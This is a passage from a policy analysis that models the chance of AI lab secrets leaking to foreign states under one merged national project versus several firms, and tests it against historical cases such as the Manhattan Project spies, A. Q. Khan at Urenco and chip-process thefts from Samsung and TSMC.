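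These ratios can't be applied directly to AI secrets. Most of the incidents in the survey were phishing, meaning fake messages that try to trick staff, and many did no harm. Large companies also notice and record more of their incidents. The survey mainly reflects attackers who send the same message to everyone, while a state chooses its targets by the information they hold.

The risk of theft by insiders probably grows faster with company size. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of deliberately passing it to a spy. The yearly chance of at least one theft is then 2 per cent with 20 such people and 18 per cent with 200. Splitting the company doesn't change the combined risk if all 200 people still know the secret, and a large company can get its risk as low as a small one's by telling as few people. Aschenbrenner thinks only dozens of people at a lab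 need the key details of any given breakthrough.

### Fixed costs and bigger prizes

Much of the cost of security doesn't depend on a company's size. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person watching the network at all times takes at least four full-time employees, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. Keeping two people on watch takes about ten, which is a fifth of the staff at a company of 50 but only about 0.2 per cent of Anthropic's 5,300.

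Security also costs small companies more money per employee. If a serious security programme costs $20 million a year plus $5,000 for each employee, a company of 5,000 pays $9,000 per employee and a company of 50 pays $405,000. RAND's higher security levels add items that are just as hard to scale down, such as shielded rooms and government-standard vetting.

But an AI lab with 50 people may be rich, and $20 million is only 2 per cent of the $1 billion that Safe Superintelligence raised. A small lab can also rent part of its protection from a cloud company, though the cloud company then holds its secrets too. Compared with a large company, a small lab has fewer old accounts to close when people leave, and its staff are more likely to notice a stranger in the office. Even amateurs can exploit open accounts and unnoticed visitors, so a small lab that is careful about such things may protect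 itself from less skilled attackers without a large budget.

Fixed costs matter most when only a large company can afford the security needed to stop a given grade of attacker. Suppose a large developer that can withstand OC4 operations is split into ten companies that can withstand only OC3. Before the split, a foreign state would need one of its few OC5 operations, costing up to $1 billion. Afterwards, an OC4 operation costing up to $10 million could be enough, and the state could attack all ten companies for up to $100 million. If the large developer couldn't withstand OC4 operations either, splitting it would take away no protection against states.

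The large developer is also a more valuable target, because one successful operation could yield its weights, code and research plans together. A state would be more willing to mount an OC5 operation against it than against any of ten companies that each held a tenth of the material. Smaller companies are less attractive targets only if their secrets differ from one another's.

Google's experience suggests that a large budget doesn't guarantee protection against insiders. Ding was already copying files there in 2022. Aschenbrenner thought Google DeepMind perhaps had the best security of any AI lab, thanks to Google's infrastructure, but in 2024 the lab still placed itself on the lowest level of its own security scale. Quantitative trading firms, some with only a few hundred employees, offer some evidence that a company can be secure without being large. Aschenbrenner reports that people in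 the business told him an hour's conversation could give away their firm's whole advantage, yet these firms keep their secrets. They can also pay very well and, unlike Californian labs, enforce long non-compete clauses.

Competition affects how much security a company is willing to accept. Aschenbrenner describes a collective problem: a precaution that slows research by 10 per cent may be good for the country but bad for a lab that adopts it alone. Over a year, that slowdown would set the lab back about five weeks, and American developers have overtaken each other for first place in less time than that. A single American developer whose nearest rivals were four to ten months behind could accept the delay and stay ahead. But without competitors at home, it might also feel safe enough to skip the precaution unless a government required it.

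## Calculating leakage for one firm, a few or many

Breaking up a large AI company gives attackers more networks to break into, but it can also leave fewer people who could leak each secret. A simple model can combine these effects. Its numbers are illustrative, so the percentages matter less than how much they change when an assumption does.

### A model with two leak rates

Suppose N firms hold the same secret and employ T insiders in total, an insider being anyone with access to a holder's internal systems. Each firm adds a leak rate a, whatever its size, because it has its own network, suppliers and old accounts to protect. Each insider adds a much smaller rate b, because anyone may talk too freely, take a bribe or fall for a trick. The leak rate of the whole industry is

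H = aN + bT

If leaks occur at random and independently, the chance of at least one within t years is

chance of a leak = 1 − exp(−Ht)

A leak here means the secret reaches one particular outsider, such as a foreign state. Domestic rivals learn secrets far more often, mostly through new hires, and they enter the model later.

Let a be 0.05, or one leak per firm every twenty years, let b be 0.00002, and let T be 10,000. The insiders together then add 0.2 leaks a year. 200 people who know the full secret would add the same number if each had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of passing it to a spy.

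| Firms | Leak rate per year | Chance within 4 months | Chance within 10 months | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 8% | 19% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 14% | 31% | 36% |
| 20 | 1.20 | 33% | 63% | 70% |

With these values, one extra firm adds as much risk as 2,500 extra insiders. The British survey of security breaches gives some support for a ratio of this size. Fitting the same formula to its figures for medium-sized and large businesses gives a ratio of about 4,000 employees per firm, though most of the incidents in those figures were phishing.

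*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) provides a rough precedent for the value of b. It uses nearly the same formula to estimate how long a conspiracy can stay hidden, with the rate per person taken from three scandals that whistle-blowers exposed. The table shows the model's results with each of those rates in place of b.

| Source of b | People | Years hidden | b | One firm | Five firms | Twenty firms |
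|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, a US surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0000041 | 9% | 25% | 65% |
| Tuskegee, an unethical syphilis study | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0000042 | 9% | 25% | 65% |
| Illustrative value | – | – | 0.00002 | 22% | 36% | 70% |
| Faulty forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 | 92% | 93% | 97% |

The number of firms matters a lot if insiders are as discreet as the staff in the first two cases. If they leak at the FBI rate, one firm is almost as likely to leak as twenty, and only letting fewer people know helps much.

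These rates are weak evidence about AI companies. Grimes counted whole workforces as the people who knew, which makes each person look more discreet than they were. Grimes also chose only scandals that came out, which makes people look less discreet. The whistle-blowers wanted to expose wrongdoing, which is a different motive from selling a training method. The formula also leaves out attacks from outside. No comparable source exists for a, so its value is a guess.

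### Growth and stronger attacks

Merging five firms into one removes four firms' worth of fixed risk, or 0.2 leaks a year. Adding 10,000 insiders would restore that risk. A merged project that stays at 10,000 insiders leaks less than the five firms did, but one that grows past 20,000 leaks more. The merged project could also shrink, since five competitors duplicate a lot of work. With 4,000 insiders, its chance of a leak within a year would be 12 per cent.

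Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, raises the possibility that a merged project would grow. They argue that some of the attack surface depends on the number of projects and some on their total size, so a big enough single project could be less secure than several smaller ones. Their example is three labs with 100 staff each being replaced by a national project with 1,000. In the model, that merger still cuts the one-year chance of a leak from 14 to 7 per cent, because the 700 extra people add less risk than the loss of two firms removes. Growth becomes a problem only when it adds many thousands of people, which it might, because Anthropic alone already employs more than 5,000.

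A single project may also attract stronger attacks. If attacks were 1.8 times as strong and all its leak rates rose in proportion, H would go from 0.25 to 0.45, the same as for five firms. But stronger attacks don't increase accidental leaks, such as an engineer saying too much at a party. If accidents account for half of the single project's leak rate, attacks would have to be 2.6 times as strong to cancel its advantage. If all leaks do rise in proportion to attacks, a project that used government help to halve both of its leak rates could withstand attacks 3.6 times as strong before it did worse than the five firms.

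### How many firms hold the secret

So far all the firms have held the same secret. Suppose instead that five firms with 2,000 insiders apiece each hold a different fifth of it. Each firm has a leak rate of 0.09, which gives it an 8.6 per cent chance of leaking within a year. The chance that at least one of them leaks is still 36 per cent, but a thief who needs the whole secret has to succeed five times. The chance that all five leak in the same year is about one in 200,000.

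Few AI secrets can be split evenly among five firms. A training pipeline might be, but a compact idea such as gradient clipping can't. In a more realistic case, some of the five firms hold the whole secret and the others have none of it.

| Firms that hold the secret, out of five | Chance of a leak within a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 24% |
| 4 | 30% |
| 5 | 36% |

One merged firm with 10,000 insiders has a 22 per cent chance of a leak. Five firms are therefore safer than one if only one or two of them hold the secret, and more dangerous if three or more do. Twenty firms are safer than one if no more than four hold it, and more dangerous otherwise.

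A merged firm can get the same benefit by compartmentalising. If only 2,000 of its 10,000 insiders can actually reach the secret, its chance of a leak also falls to 8.6 per cent. But the firm has to keep enforcing that separation even when managers want their teams to share, whereas splitting the company imposes it from outside.

Overlap also changes over time, because each rival that learns the secret becomes another place to steal it from. The formula above assumes a constant number of holders. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) gives the general version, which adds up the leak rate over the whole period. Suppose one of five firms has the secret at the start of the year and another learns it every three months. The number of holders averages 2.5 over the year, so the total is 2.5 × 0.09 = 0.225, and the chance that the secret reaches the foreign state is 20 per cent. If the first firm had remained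 the only holder, the chance would have been 8.6 per cent.

One leak every three months may be optimistic. If 200 people know a technique, at today's rates one of them leaves for a competitor every three to five weeks. Some will keep quiet and some will join a firm that already has the technique, but within a year five firms could easily have a technique that only one had at the start. Many small firms would therefore each keep a separate set of secrets only if they started with different ones and stopped hiring each other's staff.

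### The weakest firm and shared suppliers

Real firms differ in how well they protect themselves, and an attacker can choose among them. Suppose five firms have leak rates of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.15, which still average 0.05. If attackers spread their effort evenly, the chance of a leak within a year is 36 per cent, as before. If they put it all into the weakest firm, that firm's rate rises fivefold to 0.75. Adding the 0.2 from insiders gives a 61 per cent chance of a leak within a year.

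Halving the rates of the four better firms would then have no effect. Bringing the weakest firm down from 0.15 to 0.04 would cut the chance from 61 to 33 per cent. The calculation exaggerates somewhat, since the fifth attack on the same firm is probably less likely to succeed than the first, but this doesn't change the order of the results.

Security varies between developers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some have committed to protecting their weights against criminal gangs and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. Having more firms makes it more likely that at least one has poor security. If each firm independently has a 10 per cent chance of poor security, the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent with five firms and 88 per cent with twenty.

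After a merger, attackers can no longer choose among firms, but the chance of a leak depends on whose security the merged project adopts. If the project faces all the attacks that the five firms faced, the chance is 22 per cent with the best firm's security and 61 per cent with the worst firm's.

These changes had a larger effect than the merger in the basic model, which lowered the chance from 36 to 22 per cent. Reducing the number of holders from five to one lowered the chance to 9 per cent, and repairing the weakest firm lowered it by 28 percentage points. Overlap and the weakest firm can therefore matter more than the number of firms.

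Firms that share a supplier can all leak through the same break-in. If 0.02 of each firm's 0.05 risk comes from a contractor or cloud host, and all five firms use the same one, they run that risk once between them instead of five times. The chance of a leak then falls from 36 to 31 per cent, or from 70 to 56 per cent for twenty firms. But sharing a supplier raises the risk when each firm holds a different fifth of the secret. One break-in could then expose all five parts, so the chance of losing the whole secret within a year rises from one in 200,000 to about one in 50.

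### When outsiders can find the secret themselves

Having more firms can lead to earlier independent discovery at home, which increases the number of people who know the secret, just as hiring does. Discovery abroad ends containment no matter how well American firms protect it. If a foreign developer would need ten months on average to find the secret alone, and is equally likely to succeed at any moment, its rate of discovery is 1.2 a year. The average containment time in years is one divided by the sum of this rate and the annual leak rate.

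| Firms holding the secret | Average wait for a leak | Average containment time if discovery abroad takes ten months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 months | 8.3 months |
| 5 | 27 months | 7.3 months |
| 20 | 10 months | 5.0 months |

Going from one firm to five shortens the average wait for a leak by 21 months, but it shortens containment by only one month. The number of firms matters most for secrets that outsiders would take years to discover on their own. If a competent rival will reach a capability within a year anyway, merging an industry is a very large intervention that adds little delay.

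### The case for a single project

Proposals to merge American AI development are usually made with a race against China in mind. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Forethought examined what would change if the government replaced several projects with one, either by merging them all or by shutting down all but the leader.

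A single project's weights should be harder to steal, because it would have fewer security systems to defend, more money to defend them with, and probably the best protection the government has. But China would have a stronger motive to steal them and might start sooner, before the defences were ready. Forethought can't tell which effect is larger, and suggests that the answer depends on the thief. A criminal gang has no special reason to try harder just because a project is national. In the model, such a gang's chance of stealing the weights falls from 36 to 22 per cent, but China's doesn't fall if its attacks become at least 1.8 times as strong. Merging may therefore do more to keep a dangerous model from criminals and smaller states than to keep it from China.

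Readers who commented on the note objected to the comparison. A single project with all the computing power would be further ahead on any given date, so its model would be more tempting to steal. They thought the two arrangements should be compared at the same level of capability, where the models are equally worth stealing and the single project protects its model better. The authors replied that if the United States put everything into one national project, China would have more reason to believe that AGI mattered above all else and that the United States meant to dominate, so it would try harder to steal even an equally capable model.

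The commenters are right that the comparison should hold capability fixed, but a project that develops a capability sooner also has to keep it secret for longer. Suppose five separate firms would develop a capability ten months before China could without a leak, and merging them into a single project would bring it six months earlier. The single project would then have to keep the secret for sixteen months instead of ten. Its chance of a leak in that time is 28 per cent, against 31 per cent for the five firms over ten months. The extra six months remove most of the single project's security advantage, though the country also has the capability for longer.

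The remaining disagreement is about Beijing's reasoning, on which nobody has good evidence. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* gives one reason to think the signal would add little. The more American companies describe advanced AI as a danger that justifies controls on China, the more reason China already has to treat them as part of a national-security project. If attacks are 1.8 times as strong under either arrangement, the one-year chance of a leak is 36 per cent for one project and 56 per cent for five firms, so merging lowers the chance by more than it does in the basic model.

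Other commenters doubted that the government could secure several projects as well as one, since the group is only as safe as its weakest member. Forethought thinks the government could provide or require strong security at all of them, but acknowledges that it lacks expertise on this. If such help halved both leak rates at all five firms, their chance of a leak would be 20 per cent, slightly lower than the 22 per cent for a single project without help. A single project with the same help would have a 12 per cent chance.

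The most detailed argument for a secured national project is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), from the consultancy Gladstone AI. It draws on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers and AI researchers. Harris and Harris conclude that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier labs, and advise the government to assume that China knows every algorithmic secret the labs have. One former OpenAI researcher told them that two flaws together would have let someone reach the company's most valuable weights and copy them out unnoticed, and that the flaws stayed open for months after staff had reported them.

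Their remedy is expensive and intrusive. They want new data centres far from cities, parts that don't come from China, deep background checks and continuous monitoring of staff, including their phones and laptops. They admit that this would slow research and exclude some of the best researchers, many of whom come from abroad. They also want the project to disrupt Chinese AI efforts, because they don't believe that defences alone will be enough.

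A single site is also vulnerable to sabotage. Harris and Harris estimate that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for at least six months. The cost estimate came from a special forces operator, and the repair time from the data centre's head of security. After such an attack, a national project with only one site would have to stop work or move to a less secure building, where its weights would be easier to steal. Several companies with separate data centres would be harder to halt this way.

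Outsiders can't check much of this evidence, since most of the witnesses are anonymous and long passages are blacked out. Harris and Harris report that lab insiders said foreign states regularly stole leading models' weights, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Both can be true, because a competent thief can steal weights without leaving evidence. The leakage model doesn't help decide between them either, because five firms with a combined leak rate of 0.45 a year would still have a 26 per cent chance of no leak in three years.

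If Harris and Harris are right about the labs, their evidence supports better security more than a merger. When leak rates are as high as in the FBI row of the earlier table, going from five firms to one changes almost nothing. This fits their own advice that the government should secure the existing labs even if it never starts a national project.

A badly run merger could also make matters worse. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a central project without enough caution and security may harm national security more than the present arrangement does. Harris and Harris consulted officials and specialists, most of whom doubted that the government could run such a project day to day. They therefore propose a partnership with the companies, in which the government would supervise security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

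In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes extending the partnership to American allies and concentrating frontier training at facilities with extensive security controls. In the model, an allied project would benefit from having fewer sites, but each country it admitted would add officials and engineers whom a spy could approach, and the project would have to rely on that country's government to vet them.

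### The case for private companies

Governments can also impose strict security without owning or merging companies. *Soft Nationalization* considers a merger of the American labs legally, politically and practically unlikely, and expects Washington to gain control over them gradually through its existing powers. A government imposing security this way could concentrate on the firm with the weakest security. In the earlier example, strengthening that one firm cut the chance of a leak from 61 to 33 per cent and left all five firms in business.

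Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, makes a broader case for leaving AGI to private companies, provided people and governments around the world can buy shares in them. He points to American defence contractors, which are mostly privately owned but work under security clearances, export rules and resident government inspectors. The government could likewise insist on vetting an AI company's technical staff, or halt its development until it met a security standard. He takes no position on whether there should be one such company or several. Having only a few would give the government and the leading company more influence over how AI develops, whereas if there were many, a rival could sell whatever a cautious company held back.

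Wide ownership could reduce theft by weakening the motive for it. Bostrom suggests letting a single foreign country, even a strategic rival, own perhaps 20 per cent of the company. A government that shares in the profits has less to gain from damaging those profits. He expects only a modest effect, because a rival state would still worry about depending on American technology and would probably keep its own programme.

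His plan would also raise the risk of leaks. To make it harder for any one government to seize the company, he would spread its data centres over several countries as far as security allows. If three foreign sites each added as much risk as another firm, a single company's leak rate would rise from 0.25 to 0.40, and its chance of a leak within a year from 22 to 33 per cent. Attacks would then have to weaken by more than a third to bring that chance back to 22 per cent. A minority shareholding seems unlikely to persuade an intelligence service to reduce its attacks that much.

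Other arguments about ownership have little to do with secrecy. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if investors abandon them. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes such plans and describes them as a demand that every major new technology eventually provokes. Changing the owner need not reduce the number of organizations that hold the secrets, since two companies could become two national laboratories with the same secrets.

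### The case for breaking companies up

The best-known security argument for smaller companies predates the current AI industry. Executives had warned that antitrust action against Google, Facebook and Amazon would help China. In *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech*, Sitaraman (2020) replied that several of the big companies were working in China or trying to enter the market. Google had announced an AI centre in Beijing, Microsoft had built a version of Windows for the Chinese government, and Amazon was expanding its data centres in China. Since Chinese policy requires private companies to share technology with the military, he thought this work probably strengthened China's armed forces.

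He thinks breaking up the companies would help because Beijing can easily pressure a few giants that depend on Chinese customers. If there were many smaller firms, some would find other suppliers or stay out of China. He acknowledges that small firms with thin profits might need the Chinese market even more, but thinks the giants' behaviour is evidence against this.

None of this concerns how often secrets leak from a firm that is trying to keep them, but it can still be put into the model. Suppose that doing business in China adds 0.2 to a firm's leak rate. One giant firm that operates there then has a rate of 0.45 and a 36 per cent chance of a leak within a year. If it is split into ten firms and only two stay in China, the chance depends on which firms hold the secret. If all ten hold it, the combined rate is 1.1 and the chance rises to 67 per cent. If only two hold it, both outside China,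 the chance falls to 13 per cent.

The argument also applies less well to today's frontier developers than to the companies Sitaraman had in mind. Anthropic, for example, doesn't sell access to Claude in China. The bigger commercial link with China is now through American data contractors, and breaking up the developers wouldn't change those contractors.

Sitaraman's other two arguments have held up better. He expects competition to produce more innovation than protecting national champions would. His example is the 1980s, when Japan supported its electronics giants while the United States pursued IBM under antitrust law, giving new companies such as Microsoft and Apple room to grow. Faster innovation can lengthen a lead even if leaks become more frequent, provided the gains stay in the country. But those new companies needed far less capital than a frontier AI developer does. Sitaraman proposes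 more public money to meet high research costs, but he wrote before any single developer had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing.

He also quotes Michael Chertoff, a former US secretary of homeland security, who warned that relying on one national champion means "artificially concentrating vulnerability in a single point". This is a good argument about sabotage, failure and supply, since a country with five developers can lose one and carry on. It is much weaker for secrets, because if one company leaks what all five know, the other four can't make it secret again.

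A government that favours break-ups can still take leaks into account. Carnegie Endowment (2019) recommended that any remedy for illegal conduct, especially a break-up, be designed to protect national security, and that Congress hear from security experts first. A court could, for example, order that only one successor keep a sensitive capability. In the model, if there were ten equal successors, the sole holder would have a leak rate of 0.07 and a 7 per cent chance of a leak within a year, compared with 22 per cent for the original company. If all ten kept the capability, the chance would be 50 per cent. The order would also have to deal with people at the other nine companies who remember how the capability works.

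### Secrecy and concentrated power

Forethought opposes a single project, though with great uncertainty, and its main reason is concentration of power rather than leaks. A project without competitors would control far more of the most capable AI, work more closely with the government, and face fewer outsiders with the skill to notice abuse. In the worst case, a small group could use it to take power permanently. Harris and Harris share the concern and want controls like those on nuclear weapons, so that no one person or group could use the technology unchecked. But they consider a superintelligence under Chinese control a worse danger.

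Having several companies is only a partial safeguard. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the heads of frontier companies to an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. Each can decide to release a model that others might later use to harm millions. Adding a company adds another person with that power, even though each company then has a smaller share of the market.

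Some remedies for concentrated power would increase leaks. Forethought suggests that a central project could do only the basic training and safety tests, then share models close to the frontier with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. If the project gave the weights to five companies with 1,000 insiders each, the leak rate would be 0.25 + 5 × 0.07 = 0.60 and the chance of a leak within a year would be 45 per cent, higher than for the five original firms. Sharing only older models, or giving companies access without the weights, would limit what a thief could get.

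The model also counts every disclosure as a failure. The three cases behind Grimes's estimates were a secret surveillance programme, patients left without treatment and false evidence in criminal trials, and the public benefited from each leak. A project that trained its staff to be discreet enough to protect a dangerous capability would also make them less likely to reveal that its leaders were misusing it. Such a project would need a protected way for staff to report misconduct to an outside body, such as a court or congressional committee, without revealing the technical secret.

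## Checking the calculation against earlier secret technologies

The leakage model depends on two guessed rates, the leak rate per organisation that holds a secret and the leak rate per insider. Past losses of secret technology offer a rough test of both. The table covers atomic weapons, uranium enrichment, chipmaking and defence contracting.

| Secret | Organisations that held it | People with access | Channel | Time saved |
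|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium bomb, 1945 | One American programme with British and Canadian partners | About 125,000 staff at the peak, few of whom knew the design | Spies on the staff | 0 to 3 years |
| Urenco's centrifuges, 1972–75 | Partners in three countries, plus contractors | Unknown | Employee of a subcontractor | Unknown, possibly years |
| Samsung's 18-nanometre memory process, 2016 | Samsung, with two rivals at a similar level | Unknown | Engineers who joined a new competitor | Unknown; Samsung had spent five years on it |
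| TSMC's 2-nanometre process, 2023–25 | TSMC | Unknown | Former employee at an equipment supplier | None known |
| Military aircraft data, 2016 | A long chain of contractors | About 50 staff at the firm that lost it | Hacking | Unknown |

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was a single programme under military control. Most of its workers knew only their own task, and many at the uranium plants did not know they were helping make a bomb. Soviet intelligence still obtained about 10,000 pages of technical material. Its best sources were Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory who each passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. Both were communists who had volunteered to spy.

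Compartmentalisation limited what some spies could give away. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, could supply only rough sketches and a piece of the bomb's trigger. But the laboratory, which held the programme's most valuable secret, was also its least compartmentalised part. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, had insisted that the scientists discuss one another's problems freely, so Fuchs knew much more than his own calculations.

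Historians have identified four Soviet spies at Los Alamos. The fourth, the engineer Oscar Seborer, stayed hidden for 70 years, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Project* (2019). If 5,000 people worked there for two and a half years, which is probably too high, the expected number of spies at the model's rate of 0.00002 leaks per insider per year is 0.25. The real number was at least sixteen times that, which implies a rate of about 0.00032, slightly above the rate Grimes drew from the FBI scandal. If the staff of AI companies leaked that often, a secret with 10,000 insiders would have a 96 per cent chance of leaking within a year from one firm and a 97 per cent chance from five.

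Los Alamos may have been unusually prone to leaks. The Soviet Union was a wartime ally whose ideology appealed to many scientists, and the project needed talent too badly to be selective. Its security officers also put much of their effort into keeping the project secret from Congress. Still, the case undermines the model's assumption that insiders are very discreet, and therefore the idea that merging companies would make much difference.

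The project was also less of a single organisation than it looks. In an interview with the Nuclear Museum, the historian John Earl Haynes explains that Roosevelt and Churchill had partly merged their countries' programmes, and that for a couple of years Moscow learned about the American work mainly from Britain. Fuchs came to the United States with a British delegation. Counting the project as a single holder would leave out Britain, where Soviet intelligence did best. Sharing a national AI project with allies could create a similar risk.

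A second leak of the same secret was very useful to the Soviet scientists, although it adds nothing in the model because the outsider already has the secret. Hall's material was less detailed than Fuchs's but confirmed it, according to a US Energy Department history on OSTI. The scientists had reason to fear execution if their first test failed, and two matching designs made it less likely that the FBI had planted a false one. In the containment formula, T = min(D, L + U), the second source shortened U, the time needed to put stolen material to use. If several AI companies had the same secret, a thief could compare copies in the same way.

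Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb programme vary. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a copy of the American one, in August 1949. The historian David Holloway thinks it could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without spies, a saving of two to three years. In 1994, FAS, an association of American scientists, cited estimates of about two years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, points out that Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously that they may have saved no time, though the data removed a lot of uncertainty. Some saving is likely because checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, but none of these figures comes from a detailed reconstruction of what the Soviet programme would have done without spies.

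Fuchs described the plutonium bomb to his Soviet contact in June 1945, before the Americans tested it. L was therefore about zero, and U was about four years. The Soviet Union spent those years building reactors and factories and finding uranium. It had too little good ore to make a uranium bomb quickly, because the Western allies had tried to buy up the world's supply. The stolen design helped it work around this shortage, and AI developers with too few chips can use stolen insights in the same way.

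The American government also helped the Soviet program by releasing the Smyth Report, an official account of the American bomb project, five days after bombing Hiroshima. It did so partly to make clear what former staff could and could not discuss. The report left out important technical details, but Soviet engineers could learn from it which problems they had to solve, and spies filled in some of the gaps. The model adds up leaks as if each had a separate effect, so it doesn't account for how this publication made the stolen material more useful.

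### A subcontractor in the Urenco consortium

Urenco is a consortium that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded to enrich uranium with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning tubes that separate the kind of uranium needed for reactors and bombs. The Dutch partner gave some of its research to FDO, a small engineering consultancy in Amsterdam. In May 1972 FDO hired a Pakistani metallurgist, Abdul Qadeer Khan, on the recommendation of his professors and a former fellow student.

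Under Urenco's rules, a committee of the three governments had to approve any foreigner who would see its more sensitive secrets. According to Albright's *Peddling Peril*, FDO avoided this check by estimating that Khan's work on metals would expose him only to less sensitive material. A Dutch official then cleared him for low-level Dutch information but nothing from Britain or Germany. *The Khan Affair* (2021), a summary of a British government file, attributes his later access to a misunderstanding about that clearance. In either account, Britain and Germany had no chance to object.

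Once Khan was inside, the limits on his access did little to restrict him. His colleagues liked him and treated him as the project's expert on materials. He also spoke Dutch and German, and FDO had more German documents than it could translate. According to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005), he spent 16 days in late 1974 working unsupervised at the enrichment plant in Almelo, translating German centrifuge designs. FDO let him take papers home and let his wife translate some of them, although she had no clearance.

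Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975. Laufer reports that Khan took copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. But the Dutch government's inquiry could not establish beyond doubt that he had deliberately taken or passed on secret data, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch archive on nuclear energy. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but the conviction was overturned two years later because he had not received a proper summons.

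Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, 28 months after Khan's return. It is unclear how long this would have taken without him. Khan wrote that making the parts at home would have "cost an enormous amount of time", so the list of suppliers may have saved more time than the drawings did. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, gives reasons to think that a determined state could have managed alone. Kemp examined 21 centrifuge programmes and concluded that technology stopped being a real barrier during the 1970s and 1980s, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports Kemp's count of 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with minimal technical resources. But that change was only beginning when Khan left the Netherlands, and Pakistan's industry was weak, so it remains plausible that he saved Pakistan some years.

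The case supports the model's conclusion that shared suppliers add risk. One consultancy held secrets from more than one partner, so a single employee could take both Dutch and German designs. The case also shows how easily an analyst can undercount the organisations that hold a secret. Three partners with a leak rate of 0.05 each would have a 14 per cent chance of at least one leak within a year. If ten contractors also held the designs and had the same leak rate, the chance would be 48 per cent.

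Khan's later career supports another assumption, that whoever receives a secret becomes another possible source of leaks. He went on to supply Iran, Libya and North Korea, and reportedly received over $100 million from sales to Libya alone.

The model has no term for failing to warn partners after a leak. Dutch officials moved Khan off centrifuge work in October 1975 because they suspected him, but they did not warn their partners. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1979), a British MP asked why the Dutch had waited "four long years". During that time, Khan wrote to former colleagues for more information and bought parts from Urenco's suppliers. An early warning might have slowed the purchases, though it could not have recovered the blueprints.

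### Chipmakers, their rivals and their suppliers

By 2016, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominated the market for DRAM, the main working memory in computers. That year a new Chinese company, CXMT, set out to compete with them but had no manufacturing process of its own, according to SemiAnalysis' *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM*. South Korean prosecutors say CXMT took Samsung's process.

The secret was Samsung's plan of roughly 600 manufacturing steps, with the temperature, pressure and equipment for each. TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026) reports that Samsung spent five years and well over a billion dollars on it. Prosecutors describe a written timetable for CXMT to get the plan by September 2016, hire key engineers by October and start making wafers by August 2018, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used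 a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*. One Samsung researcher allegedly copied out hundreds of steps by hand before leaving to join CXMT, according to a report on 96.3 Jack FM.

The trials have examined how much engineers can remember. One defendant, a 28-year Samsung veteran named Jeon, first told the court that former Samsung engineers could recreate the plan from memory. On appeal he said he thought this was impossible (이, 2026, *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*, "Ex-Samsung man accused of CXMT leak gets five years on appeal"). Jeon had an interest in what the court believed, so neither statement is strong evidence alone. The plan's history is better evidence. Prosecutors said CXMT's version grew from 536 steps to 615 after the company hired a specialist in ion implantation, one stage of chipmaking.

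On 22 October 2026 the Seoul High Court cut Jeon's sentence from seven years to five, because he had not worked directly on development and had testified in a related case. In April the same court had sentenced Kim, a former Samsung manager, to six years and four months, and convicted an executive and an employee of a partner company, according to Miami Herald's *Ex-Samsung manager gets 6 years, 4 months in chip leak case*. These sentences came about a decade after the leak, and CXMT is now China's biggest DRAM producer.

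The model treats leaks as random, but prosecutors say CXMT kept recruiting until it had what it needed. When one engineer's knowledge ran out, they say, it hired another who knew the missing part. Splitting a secret among employees is therefore less effective than the model suggests, because a thief can look for people who know the missing parts instead of waiting for several unlikely leaks. The case also fits the assumption about overlap, since CXMT needed to hire staff from only one of three companies with comparable processes.

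In the case involving an equipment supplier, an engineer named Chen Li-ming left TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. He joined the marketing division of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary, which sells machines to TSMC. From the second half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, he asked former colleagues for confidential details of TSMC's newest process, and they let him photograph the material. He wanted to help his new employer improve its etching machines and sell more of them to TSMC, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026).

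TSMC noticed irregularities and reported them in July 2025. In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and three TSMC engineers to between two and six years. It fined the subsidiary NT$150 million, about $4.8 million, for failing to supervise him. The court will suspend the fine if the subsidiary pays TSMC NT$100 million and the treasury NT$50 million. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the two longest sentences, according to 謝 (2026), *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞* ("Two former engineers' sentences of 10 and 6 years final in TSMC leak case").

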